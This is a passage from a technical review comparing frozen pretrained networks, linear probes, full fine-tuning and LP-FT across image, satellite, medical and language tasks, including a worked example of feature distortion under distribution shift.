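| Task | Linear head, frozen | Linear head, fine-tuned | UperNet, frozen | UperNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded areas | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.915 | 0.919 |
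| Burned areas | 0.680 | 0.894 | 0.845 | 0.892 |
| Cocoa farms and small mines | 0.639 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.830 |

Fine-tuning raised the scores by 0.056 to 0.214 with the linear head, but by only 0.004 to 0.047 with UperNet. The frozen network therefore already held much of what the linear head lacked, partly in its earlier layers. This agrees with the experiments where a probe did best on features from an intermediate layer. Most of the comparisons that follow use a linear probe or leave out the larger head on a frozen network, so they may overstate how much freezing lowers scores when a larger head can be trained. Each score here comes from a single run of an experimental version of TerraMind, so the smallest differences mean little.

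### Fine distinctions

The largest reported gap between a probe and fine-tuning comes from recognising typefaces. Chen, Lowe and Zinn (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification*, generated about 226,000 images of text in 394 font variants from 32 families. Many variants differ only in weight, the thickness of the strokes, and some neighbouring weights are only a few pixels apart. They then adapted the base-size DINOv2 in several ways and, for comparison, fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50. These are the accuracies after 50 epochs:

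| Method | Parameters trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, linear probe | 0.6 million | 36.6% |
| DINOv2, full fine-tuning | 87.2 million | 93.4% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 0.9 million | 98.7% |
| ResNet-50, full fine-tuning | 25.6 million | 98.8% |

Chen and colleagues score each mistake by severity, with 0.2 to 0.4 for the wrong weight within a font family, 0.7 for the wrong family in the same general style, and 1 for the wrong style, such as a serif font (with small feet on the letters) mistaken for a sans-serif one. Their figures imply that the probe's mistakes averaged about 0.59, so it often chose the wrong family, not just a neighbouring weight.

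DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, and its pre-training included no task that depended on the thickness of a letter's stroke. The probe probably failed because DINOv2's features mostly capture what a picture shows, although Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also gave the probe only the last layer's features, and earlier layers may hold more detail about strokes.

They attribute the weaker result of full fine-tuning to overfitting, because its validation loss rose increasingly far above its training loss. Longer training brought full fine-tuning to 95.9%, still below LoRA. Overfitting from too many parameters cannot be the whole explanation, since the ResNet-50 trained 25.6 million parameters on the same images and did as well as LoRA. The learning rate, 0.0001 for every method, may also have been too high, since Wu's full fine-tuning had failed on infant cries at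 that rate.

Frozen features can sometimes support fine distinctions. A linear probe on frozen DINOv3 identified plants and animals with 89.8% accuracy on iNaturalist 2021, a large and difficult collection of species. Web photographs show a great variety of living things, and species differ in shape, colour and pattern. As with the breeds and the cars, accuracy depends on whether pre-training produced features for the particular distinction.

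Image forensics relies on faint local traces, such as inconsistent noise or compression, to mark the pixels of a photograph that someone has altered. DINOv3's pre-training used no labels for altered regions, and its objective did not depend on finding them. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adapted three sizes of DINOv3 with a small decoder, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. It scored the results by F1, which falls when a system misses altered pixels or marks genuine ones.

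| Training data | DINOv3 size | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mixture of four datasets | Large | 0.847 | 0.826 |
| 5,123 images from one dataset | Large | 0.774 | 0.681 |
| 5,123 images from one dataset | Base | 0.613 | 0.110 |
| 5,123 images from one dataset | Small | 0.502 | 0.221 |

The large DINOv3 beat the best earlier specialised detectors with either method; those detectors averaged 0.677 on the first set of tests and 0.530 on the second. With only 5,123 images, full fine-tuning scored far below LoRA, and the two smaller networks trained unstably. Yu and colleagues argue that LoRA preserves useful pre-trained features that full fine-tuning overwrites. However, they used the same learning rate, 0.0003, for both methods, so the instability may partly reflect a rate that suited LoRA better. The comparison covers two ways of training the backbone and does not measure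 how well a frozen one would do.

### Distance from the pre-training data

Networks for satellite images can be used to test how distance from the pre-training data matters, because that data covered only some sensors and regions. The table gives each network's best mIoU across all the heads and resolutions that Schindlegger and colleagues tried.

| Task | TerraMind, frozen | TerraMind, fine-tuned | THOR, frozen | THOR, fine-tuned |
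|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded areas | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.904 |
| Cocoa farms and small mines | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| Burned areas | 0.828 | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.865 |
| Sea ice | 0.504 | 0.668 | 0.642 | 0.873 |

Both networks had been pre-trained on images from the satellite sensors that supplied the flood images, and fine-tuning made little difference on that task. The burned-area images come from a product that blends data from two satellite programmes, at 30 metres per pixel. Both networks had been pre-trained on unblended images, mostly with finer detail. Schindlegger and colleagues think this mismatch explains why fine-tuning helped more on the burned-area task. It may also explain why a much simpler network trained from scratch scored 0.901 on that task, higher than either fine-tuned network.

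The other results show that familiarity with the sensor is, on its own, a poor predictor of the gain from fine-tuning. The sea-ice task uses only radar images. TerraMind's pre-training included radar but did not emphasise it, and its frozen features did badly. THOR's pre-training had a dedicated radar objective and emphasised the Arctic, yet THOR gained even more from fine-tuning. In a task of measuring snow cover, the images came from a sensor that was included in THOR's pre-training but not in TerraMind's. Fine-tuning reduced THOR's error by 13% and TerraMind's by only 3%.

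Freezing gave better results than fine-tuning with both networks on a task of detecting methane leaks. The images came from an aircraft instrument that records 432 narrow bands of light, which the task's creators reduced to 12 to resemble satellite data. The pre-training data contained nothing from this instrument, so the target images were very different, but few of them were labelled. Schindlegger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrote general features for edges and textures while overfitting the small dataset. On another aircraft task, estimating soil properties, they had 1,732 training examples and fine-tuning gave the best result. Adapting the network is more useful when the target data differ more from the pre-training data, but it requires enough labels.

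The same pattern holds for chest X-rays, where labels are plentiful. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) used 816,183 X-rays from seven collections. None of their networks had been pre-trained on medical images. They found that frozen features from the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 did worse than fully fine-tuned networks with 86 to 89 million parameters.

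Yet fine-tuning is not always needed, even when images look very different from the pre-training data. Siméoni and colleagues applied the web-trained DINOv3, frozen, to satellite tasks. It averaged 81.6% on six classification tasks, while the best fine-tuned satellite network averaged 79.9%. On six segmentation tasks the averages were 75.9 and 72.8. DINOv3 was far larger than the fine-tuned networks, though it used only the three visible colour bands while they used all the bands available. A DINOv3 closer to their size, pre-trained on satellite images and then frozen, averaged 79.6% on classification and 74.5 on segmentation. Freezing thus reduced performance little or not at all on tasks such as finding solar panels or mapping land cover.

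The satellite-trained version did better at estimating tree height, however, with an average error of 2.02 metres on French forests, compared with 2.17 metres for the web-trained version. Measuring a physical quantity may depend more on the properties of the sensor than recognising an object does.

### Input resolution

A transformer for images cuts each picture into square patches and turns each patch into one vector. If the patches are large, a small object may share its vector with its surroundings, and the features contain little detail for a head to use. THOR accepts several patch sizes, so Schindlegger and colleagues could vary the detail while keeping the network the same. Halving the side of a patch gives four times as many patches. On the sea-ice task, with the UperNet head, the scores were:

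| Patch size (pixels per side) | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.642 | 0.873 | +0.231 |
| 8 | 0.618 | 0.833 | +0.215 |
| 16 | 0.619 | 0.569 | −0.050 |
| 32 | 0.581 | 0.540 | −0.041 |

Finer patches barely improved the frozen network, but with them, fine-tuning gave a large gain instead of a small loss. Schindlegger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning needs fine spatial detail to adapt to and can make the features worse without it.

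The evidence for this explanation is weak. Each configuration was run once, and scores on the validation images often disagreed with scores on the test images, which suggests that the two sets differ in kind. The small version of THOR with 4-pixel patches also moved in the opposite direction, scoring 0.825 when frozen and 0.660 after fine-tuning. Across all the tasks, most configurations of THOR gained 0.02 to 0.05 from fine-tuning.

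The X-ray results show more reliably which tasks benefit from detail, although they compare fine-tuned networks only with each other. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that moving from images of 224 by 224 pixels to 512 by 512 helped most with small lesions and with findings that depend on sharp boundaries. It made little difference for large structures, such as an enlarged heart. As a starting point, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2 at 224 pixels, but at 512 pixels it was better in five of the six adult collections when both used the same type of transformer. Increasing the resolution to 1,024 pixels gave a significant improvement in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and each epoch took roughly four to eight times as long.

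Finer patches also increase the memory that fine-tuning needs. When Schindlegger and colleagues fine-tuned THOR with 4-pixel patches, they could fit only two images at a time on a 46-gigabyte graphics card and had to combine the gradients of four such batches before each update. Someone with less memory may have to choose between fine-tuning with coarse patches and freezing the network with fine ones. On the sea-ice task, the frozen network with 4-pixel patches scored 0.642, and the fine-tuned network with 16-pixel patches scored 0.569.

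## How fine-tuning can lower accuracy on shifted data

Most of the comparisons so far tested networks on images from the same source as their training images, but fine-tuning can lose its advantage when the test images come from elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues trained image networks on six datasets and then tested them on ten shifted versions of the same tasks. Full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than a linear probe on new images from the training source, but 7 points less accurate on the shifted ones. They attribute the lower accuracy on shifted images to *feature distortion*, which a network with three weights can illustrate.

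### Why only some features move

Summed over the training examples, the backbone's gradient in the two-layer linear network f(x) = v · Bx is

∂L/∂B = 2 Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

where rᵢ is the error v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ on example i and v xᵢᵀ is an outer product. Now take a direction u perpendicular to every training input, so that xᵢ · u = 0 for all i. Applying the gradient to u gives

(∂L/∂B) u = 2 Σ rᵢ v (xᵢ · u) = 0

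The features of u, Bu, keep their pre-trained values throughout training, while the features of inputs that resemble the training examples change.

In plain linear regression, fine-tuning does no harm in directions absent from the training data, because the pre-trained weights for those directions stay the same. In a two-layer network, the same head multiplies all the features. Training fits the head to the features that changed, and the network then applies it to features that did not. A linear probe avoids this mismatch because it keeps all the features fixed.

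### A worked case with three weights

Suppose each input has two numbers and the correct answer is their sum, so the true weights are (1, 1). The backbone computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Pre-training has given the backbone its ideal weights, b = (1, 1). The only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1, and the shifted test input is (0, 1), whose correct answer is also 1.

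A linear probe solves v · 1 = 1 and gets v = 1. It is then right on every possible input.

Full fine-tuning minimises (vb₁ − 1)² over both layers. With very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1) b₁  
db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1) v  
db₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first line by v and the second by b₁ gives the same quantity, so v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts. The difference b₁² − v² therefore keeps its starting value, which is 1 if the head starts at v = 0. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁² = 1 + v² gives v²(1 + v²) = 1, so v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. The trained network fits the training input exactly but predicts 0.786 instead of 1 for (0, 1).

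Other starting heads give other errors:

| Head before fine-tuning | b₁ after fine-tuning | Head after fine-tuning, which is also the prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.272 | 0.786 |
| 0.5 | 1.201 | 0.832 |
| 1 (the probe's head) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 1.817 |

If the head starts at the probe's solution, the training error is already zero, so the gradients are zero and fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. This is another argument for training the head before the backbone, a recipe that Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning).

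In this example, stopping early worsens the prediction for (0, 1), because that prediction equals v, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.786 during training. Raising the head's learning rate relative to the backbone's improves the prediction. If the head's rate is ten times the backbone's, the conserved quantity becomes b₁² − v²/10 and training ends at v = 0.957.

The probe does better here only because the backbone is perfect. If pre-training had instead produced b = (0.5, 1), the probe would need v = 2 to fit the training example and would predict 2 for (0, 1). Fine-tuning from v = 0 would end at v = 0.940 and be nearly right, because it corrects the faulty weight. LP-FT would start from the probe's head, which already fits the training example, so it would stay at v = 2. It therefore keeps any of the probe's errors that do not show up in the training data.

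### The lower bound

Kumar and colleagues proved that, for networks of this two-layer form, the error of fine-tuning on shifted data stays above a positive floor at every moment of training. The result needs these conditions:

- The pre-trained features are good, meaning that they are close to a set of features from which one linear head gives the right answer on both the original and the shifted inputs.
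- The training inputs leave many directions unexplored. A typical case would have 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training inputs that span 5,000 dimensions.
- The shifted inputs vary in all directions, including those absent from training.
- The head starts from random values or zero, and training proceeds in very small steps.

The proof extends the conserved quantity of the worked case. Fine-tuning doesn't change the features in directions the training data doesn't cover, so correct predictions there require a head close to the ideal one. But moving the head that far from a random start also changes the features of the training inputs, which makes the predictions on those inputs wrong. Fine-tuning must therefore give wrong predictions either on the training inputs or in the directions they don't cover.

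The lower bound on fine-tuning's error is higher when the starting head is further from the ideal head and when the features depend more on directions the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. The bound drops as the pre-trained features get worse, and if they are poor enough, it falls below zero and no longer guarantees any error. Fine-tuning may then cancel some of the errors left by pre-training, as it did with the backbone (0.5, 1).

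In a companion result, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's as the pre-trained features approach perfection. On unshifted data, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect. For example, suppose the backbone is (0.5, 1) and the training data include (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with label 1. The best probe has v = 1.2 and predicts 0.6 and 1.2, while fine-tuning can fit both examples exactly.

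### Ten shifted test sets

These results concern linear networks and noise-free labels. To test whether deep networks behave the same way, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned or probed ResNet-50s on five datasets and CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. They chose the learning rate and stopping point on held-out images from the training source, so they did not use the shifted images for training or tuning.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe's lead |
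|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | +24.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 52.4% | 70.6% | +18.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A (photographs that networks tend to misclassify) | 27.8% | 45.7% | +17.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% | +5.9 |
| FMoW, satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | +4.6 |
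| Living-17 | Other subtypes of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | +4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 | Other subtypes of the same classes | 60.7% | 63.2% | +2.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 (new images, collected in a similar way) | 71.5% | 69.7% | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (new images, collected in a similar way) | 92.3% | 82.7% | −9.6 |
| **Average** | | 59.3% | 66.2% | +6.9 |

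On new images from the training source, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and the probe 82.9%.

Three test sets account for most of the probe's average lead, which is only 1.2 points over the other seven. The experiments on all three used CLIP networks, whose web-scale training data probably contained many paintings, drawings and unusual photographs. On DomainNet, the probe was also more accurate than fine-tuning on unshifted sketches (89.4% against 84.5%). Ordinary overfitting may have contributed to that result, because there were only about 20,000 training images.

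LP-FT combined the strengths of both methods, averaging 85.7% accuracy on unshifted data and 68.9% on shifted data. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues gave each of its two stages half the usual number of epochs, so the gain did not come from extra training. When LP-FT and fine-tuning both reached 97.2% on CIFAR-10, the original task, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL, the shifted data, and fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

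LP-FT was not always the most accurate method. On unshifted FMoW images it scored 51.8%, between the probe's 49.1% and fine-tuning's 56.5%, perhaps because the pre-trained features were weak for that task. With two CLIP networks on shifted Living-17 images, LP-FT came closer than fine-tuning to the probe's accuracy but was still 1.5 points below it.

#### Stopping early

Fine-tuning might have done worse than the probe because it trained for too long. Kumar and colleagues checked this by tuning each method's settings on the shifted test data itself, which a practitioner could not do. Fine-tuning's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, and the probe's rose to 67.1% when they tuned the strength of its penalty on large weights. This agrees with the theorem, in which no stopping point makes fine-tuning accurate enough on shifted data.

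The results varied by dataset. On FMoW, fine-tuning overtook the probe, 40.2% to 37.1%, and on STL the gap shrank to about half a point. A poor choice of when to stop training therefore explains some of the smaller gaps in the table. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was still 20 points behind.

#### How far the features moved

The theory predicts that fine-tuning changes the features of in-distribution images more than those of shifted images. Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features before and after training. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Across five datasets, each tested with fine-tuning and LP-FT, the distance was larger for in-distribution images in every comparison except fine-tuning on FMoW.

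These differences are small compared with those in the linear model, where features in unexplored directions do not move at all. On Living-17, the features of shifted images moved 89% as far as those of in-distribution images. Photographs of brown bears and black bears share most of their visual properties, so few shifted images lie wholly outside the range of the training data. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the measurements do not show that an 11% difference in movement causes a 4-point loss of accuracy.

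The starting head had a much clearer effect. LP-FT moved the features about 20 times less than fine-tuning did on Living-17 and about 30 times less on CIFAR-10. Training the head faster than the backbone, as the worked case suggests, also helped. Giving the head ten times the backbone's learning rate raised accuracy on shifted Living-17 images from 77.7% to 80.4%, compared with 82.6% for LP-FT.

### When fine-tuning wins on shifted data

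The theorem requires good features and a large shift, and Kumar and colleagues tested cases where each condition fails. To weaken the features, they replaced the network behind their Living-17 results with MoCo-v1, an older one from the same family whose ImageNet accuracy was 10 points lower. Fine-tuning was then more accurate than freezing on both unshifted images (96% against 92%) and shifted ones (71% against 66%). Fine-tuning was also more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the shift is small because the datasets' makers deliberately copied the way the original images were collected.

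How good the features are also depends on which layer the probe uses. Kumar and colleagues probed the last layer before the output. Given Odonnat and colleagues' results on corrupted images, a probe on an earlier layer might have done better still on some of these shifts.

A much larger survey found little sign of the trade-off. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, adapted more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pre-trained on ImageNet, and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets. Higher accuracy on the original data never systematically went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. The relationship took four forms:

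- On some pairs, accuracy on shifted data rose steadily with accuracy on the original data.
- On others, networks with nearly identical original accuracy differed widely on shifted data.
- On a third group, every network did badly on the shifted data.
- On the rest, the two accuracies were almost unrelated.

Across all the pairs, error on the original data was the best single predictor of error on the shifted data, apart from accuracy on another shifted dataset. The average rank correlation between original and shifted error was only about 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Labelling even a small sample from a second hospital or region therefore gives a more reliable comparison of a probe and a fine-tuned network than accuracy on the original source does.

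The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wenzel and colleagues' plots of original against shifted accuracy contain only fully fine-tuned networks, so they cannot show a trade-off between fine-tuning and freezing. In their direct comparison of the two methods, full fine-tuning was better on most of the ten tasks when all the training data was used. With ten images per class, training only the head was better on 40% of the tasks, and its advantage was clearest on shifted data.

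The quality of the features probably explains much of the remaining difference. Both studies used DomainNet, but Kumar and colleagues used a CLIP network and a cleaned version of the dataset with 40 classes. They expected a network pre-trained only on ImageNet to have poor features for sketches and paintings, and warned that fine-tuning might do better in that case. Wenzel and colleagues used such networks, and their best design still misclassified about 70% of the shifted DomainNet images. A practitioner with a broadly pre-trained network and a large expected shift has more reason to worry that fine-tuning will distort the features than one with an ImageNet network and a modest shift.

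### Why a trained head protects the features

Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT avoids distortion only when the pre-trained features are perfect, in which case a probe alone would be enough. Later work has tried to explain LP-FT's success in more realistic settings.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used the *neural tangent kernel*, the near-linear approximation behind Sun and Raskutti's early-stopping result. Let V be the head's table of weights at the start of fine-tuning and δᵢ the gap between the correct label of example i and the predicted probabilities. In this approximation, the features of an input x change by

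η Σ K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ δᵢ

where η is the learning rate and K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly the features of x and xᵢ respond to the same changes in the backbone. After a probe the predictions are better, so δᵢ is smaller and the features move less. This is the reason Kumar and colleagues gave.

Tomihari and Sato found a second reason that fine-tuning moves the features less after probing. Probing with the usual classification loss makes the head's weights much larger. Doubling those weights doubles how far a training step moves the features, but quadruples the effect on the class scores, because the moved features pass through the head again. The network can therefore reach the same scores with half as much movement.

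The head's weights grow more during probing than during full fine-tuning because a probe usually cannot classify every training example correctly, so training keeps increasing the weights to reduce the loss. A fine-tuned network soon fits its examples, after which the loss no longer drives this growth. Experiments with a transformer on several language datasets agreed with this analysis. The larger weights can also make the predicted probabilities too extreme, which temperature scaling corrects by dividing all the scores by one constant.

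A third possible reason for LP-FT's advantage is that practitioners usually give it a smaller learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning, which by itself limits how far the features move. Kumar and colleagues searched over learning rates for both methods, so this is unlikely to explain all of the advantage in their experiments.

The same benefit appears in *federated learning*, where clients such as hospitals train a shared network without pooling their data. Each client may then fine-tune the network on its own records. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, found that longer local fine-tuning raised or maintained accuracy on a client's own data while accuracy on the other clients' data kept falling. Lower learning rates, sparser updates and a pull towards the shared weights did not stop the decline. LP-FT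 balanced the two kinds of accuracy better across seven datasets. The researchers also extended the two-layer analysis to clients whose correct answers differ for the same input. Most of their networks were convolutional.

### When the task needs a new feature

LP-FT has a weakness when the pre-trained network lacks a feature that the target task requires. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network with one non-linear layer that is trained to output the sum of m + 1 features. Pre-training has found m of them, and fine-tuning must learn the last.

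A probe on the m known features cannot represent the missing one, so training the probe shifts the head's weights on the known features to compensate. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a head that is wrong for the known features as well. Boursier and Flammarion say this is why LP-FT does not reach zero test error in their setting, and a small simulation confirmed the failure.

An alternative is to train the head much faster than the backbone throughout, so that it always fits the current features. If the head trains infinitely faster and the network has one spare hidden unit with tiny initial weights, the known features stay fixed while the spare unit turns towards the missing feature. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension d and does not depend on m. Training from random weights with the same number of examples fails to recover the target.

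The proof assumes noise-free labels, Gaussian inputs and orthogonal features. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the result concerns whether features are preserved and does not measure accuracy under shift. It still identifies a case that Kumar and colleagues' proof leaves out, in which a well-fitted head is the wrong starting point for fine-tuning.

### Reports that LP-FT fails

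Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification*, reported that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) was "generally ineffective" for most image transformers when target data were scarce. Their main direct test of LP-FT adapted CONCH, a network for tissue images, to a breast-cancer dataset. In a separate comparison, they adapted CLIP to 1% of the clip art, infographics and doodles in DomainNet. On those same styles, a linear probe scored 75.5%, while training the whole network and its head scored 37.0%. On three other styles (photographs, paintings and sketches), the scores were 42.7% and 17.8%.

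Every method was trained with the same learning rate and number of epochs and scored at the last epoch, which probably harmed whole-network training most. With all the available labels, DINOv2 scored 79.0% on textures with a probe but 15.6% with whole-network training, a drop that resembles Wu's failed runs on infant cries at too high a learning rate. Elsewhere in the results, four scores for the two methods are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The study is good evidence that LP-FT still requires tuning the learning rate, but weak evidence that a well-tuned LP-FT fails.

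Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *FACT* that LP-FT suits large target datasets, because a probe trained on few examples gives a biased estimate of the right head, and fine-tuning then starts from that estimate. Their own method still begins with the two steps of LP-FT, then adds a third that trains a small classifier on randomly altered features from the adapted network. Their objection therefore supports adding to LP-FT when labels are scarce, but does not show that plain fine-tuning would be better.

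### Distortion as an untested explanation

Feature distortion has become a common explanation whenever fine-tuning scores below a probe. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares the two methods on networks pre-trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. Fine-tuning scored below the probe in 28 of 109 conditions, and the result depended heavily on the network. Fine-tuning lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average over all 24, but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average. In one case, EEGPT fell from 53.6% to 34.0%.

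The study attributes these losses to early updates from a random head. It did not test LP-FT or tuning only selected layers, which could have shown whether the random head caused the losses. Because both networks received a new head, the difference between them suggests that the pre-training objective also matters.

The most direct challenge to the original measurements comes from chemistry. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, adapted a network that had learned to predict the energies and forces of atoms to eight properties of small organic molecules. Their shifted test set contained molecules with rare, extreme values of each property. These are the average improvements over training from scratch:

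| Method | Ordinary test molecules | Molecules with extreme properties |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +17.8% | +5.6% |
| Linear probe | −37% | +7.8% |

Freezing scored about 2 points higher than fine-tuning on extreme molecules and more than 50 points lower on ordinary ones. Kumar and colleagues would predict this ranking, but the gain was very small compared with the loss. The pre-training task was about forces, and the frozen features evidently lacked much of the information needed to predict the new properties.

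Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the features moved during fine-tuning to predict one electronic property. The features moved 3.75 for ordinary test molecules and 6.54 for extreme ones. In Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, features usually moved less for shifted examples than for ordinary ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Kumar and colleagues averaged how far the features of individual images moved, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distribution of features before and after training. The two groups also studied different kinds of shift. Features of unusual inputs can move further even in the worked case with three weights. Fine-tuning from v = 0 moves the feature of the training input (1, 0) by 0.27 and that of the more extreme input (3, 0) by 0.82, because both lie along the direction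 that training changed. The linear network still predicts (3, 0) correctly, but this isn't guaranteed in a deep network.

The chemistry results point to a different kind of damage from the one in the theorem. In the theorem, the network does worse on shifted inputs because their features stay the same while the head adapts to the features of other inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' network, the features of the shifted molecules moved the most, and nitrogen and oxygen atoms, which had formed separate clusters before fine-tuning, began to mix. Continuing to train on forces alongside the new task cut feature movement on extreme molecules from 6.54 to 1.97 and raised the average gain on them to 17.1%. In both studies, keeping features near their pre-trained values helped under shift.

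## Text tasks from ELMo to large language models

Most of the image studies used a simple head, whether they froze or fine-tuned the backbone. Language researchers often gave a frozen network a much larger head, which brought its performance close to that of fine-tuning on many tasks. Large language models have since made it possible to use a frozen network without further training, by putting the labelled examples in the prompt.

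### ELMo and BERT on seven tasks

Peters and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches by adapting ELMo and the smaller version of BERT to seven datasets. ELMo uses LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, while BERT is a transformer. When they froze the pre-trained network, they learned a weighted mix of all its layers and fed it into a separate model designed for each type of task. When they fine-tuned it, they mostly added only an output layer, although ELMo also needed an attention step to link the words of two sentences.

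Five of the datasets consist of sentence pairs. In language inference, for example, the network predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Depending on the dataset, the score is accuracy, F1 or correlation with human ratings, out of 100.

| Task | ELMo, frozen | ELMo, fine-tuned | BERT, frozen | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and organisations (CoNLL 2003) | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
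| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Language inference (MultiNLI) | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Language inference (SICK-E) | 86.3 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Similarity of meaning (SICK-R) | 86.1 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Similarity of meaning (STS-B) | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |

ELMo did better frozen than fine-tuned on all five sentence-pair tasks, by about 3 points on language inference. BERT did better fine-tuned on four of them and tied on the fifth. Its largest gain was 6.7 points, on paraphrase detection. Freezing or fine-tuning made little difference to either network on named entity recognition and sentiment analysis.

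The 6.7-point gain may be an overestimate. Peters and colleagues ran frozen BERT themselves but took most of the fine-tuned scores from Devlin and colleagues, so the two figures come from different code. On MRPC's development examples, which researchers use to choose settings, frozen BERT scored 83.3 and fine-tuned BERT 86.7, a gap about half as large.

#### Similar tasks or a suitable architecture

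Peters and colleagues explain this mainly by how similar pre-training is to the target task. BERT's pre-training included judging whether one sentence follows another in a text, which is close to judging whether two sentences mean the same, while ELMo learned only to predict words. Results from Skip-thoughts, an older network that learned to predict neighbouring sentences, support this account. It scored 86.6 on SICK-R, slightly above frozen ELMo, although it trailed frozen ELMo by almost 17 points on MultiNLI.

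Language inference fits the account less well. It also compares two sentences, yet fine-tuning BERT gained at most one point there.

Their second explanation is architecture. A transformer can relate every word of one sentence to every word of the other, while an LSTM has to carry the first sentence in memory as it reads the second. When Peters and colleagues removed the attention step from fine-tuned ELMo, its score on STS-B's development examples fell from 80.2 to 38.5. Making frozen BERT process the two sentences separately lowered its score on three of four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. ELMo was also hard to fine-tune and needed a careful learning-rate schedule, which may account for some of its loss in score. BERT and ELMo differ in both pre-training and architecture, so comparing them cannot separate the explanations.

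How closely the target text resembled BERT's pre-training text had no clear effect on how much fine-tuning helped. Across five genres of MultiNLI, the gap between fine-tuned and frozen BERT ranged from −1.1 points on telephone conversations to +0.4 on fiction, and it did not correlate significantly with how far the genre's vocabulary was from the pre-training text. In the image experiments, fine-tuning often helped more on unfamiliar data. The two findings may not conflict, because all five genres are ordinary English prose or speech.

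### Large heads for frozen features, small heads for fine-tuning

Peters and colleagues also varied the head on ELMo for the named-entity task. The small head was a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that picks the best sequence of labels for the whole sentence. The large one added an LSTM that reads the features in both directions. They unfroze the fine-tuned networks layer by layer and averaged each development score over five runs.

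| Head | ELMo frozen | ELMo fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CRF only | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| LSTM and CRF | 95.5 | 95.2 |

Fine-tuning leads by 3.6 points with the small head, while freezing leads by 0.3 with the large one. Comparing the two methods with the same head therefore favours one of them. Peters and colleagues recommend adding many task-specific parameters to a frozen network and as few as possible to a fine-tuned one.

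Devlin and colleagues followed a similar plan when they tested BERT on the same named-entity task. The fine-tuned network had a plain output layer, and the frozen one had a two-layer LSTM. Fine-tuning scored 96.4 on the development set. The frozen scores depended on which layers supplied the features:

| Features from frozen BERT | Score |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 91.0 |
| Last layer | 94.9 |
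| Weighted sum of all 12 layers | 95.5 |
| Second-to-last layer | 95.6 |
| Weighted sum of the last four layers | 95.9 |
| Last four layers side by side | 96.1 |

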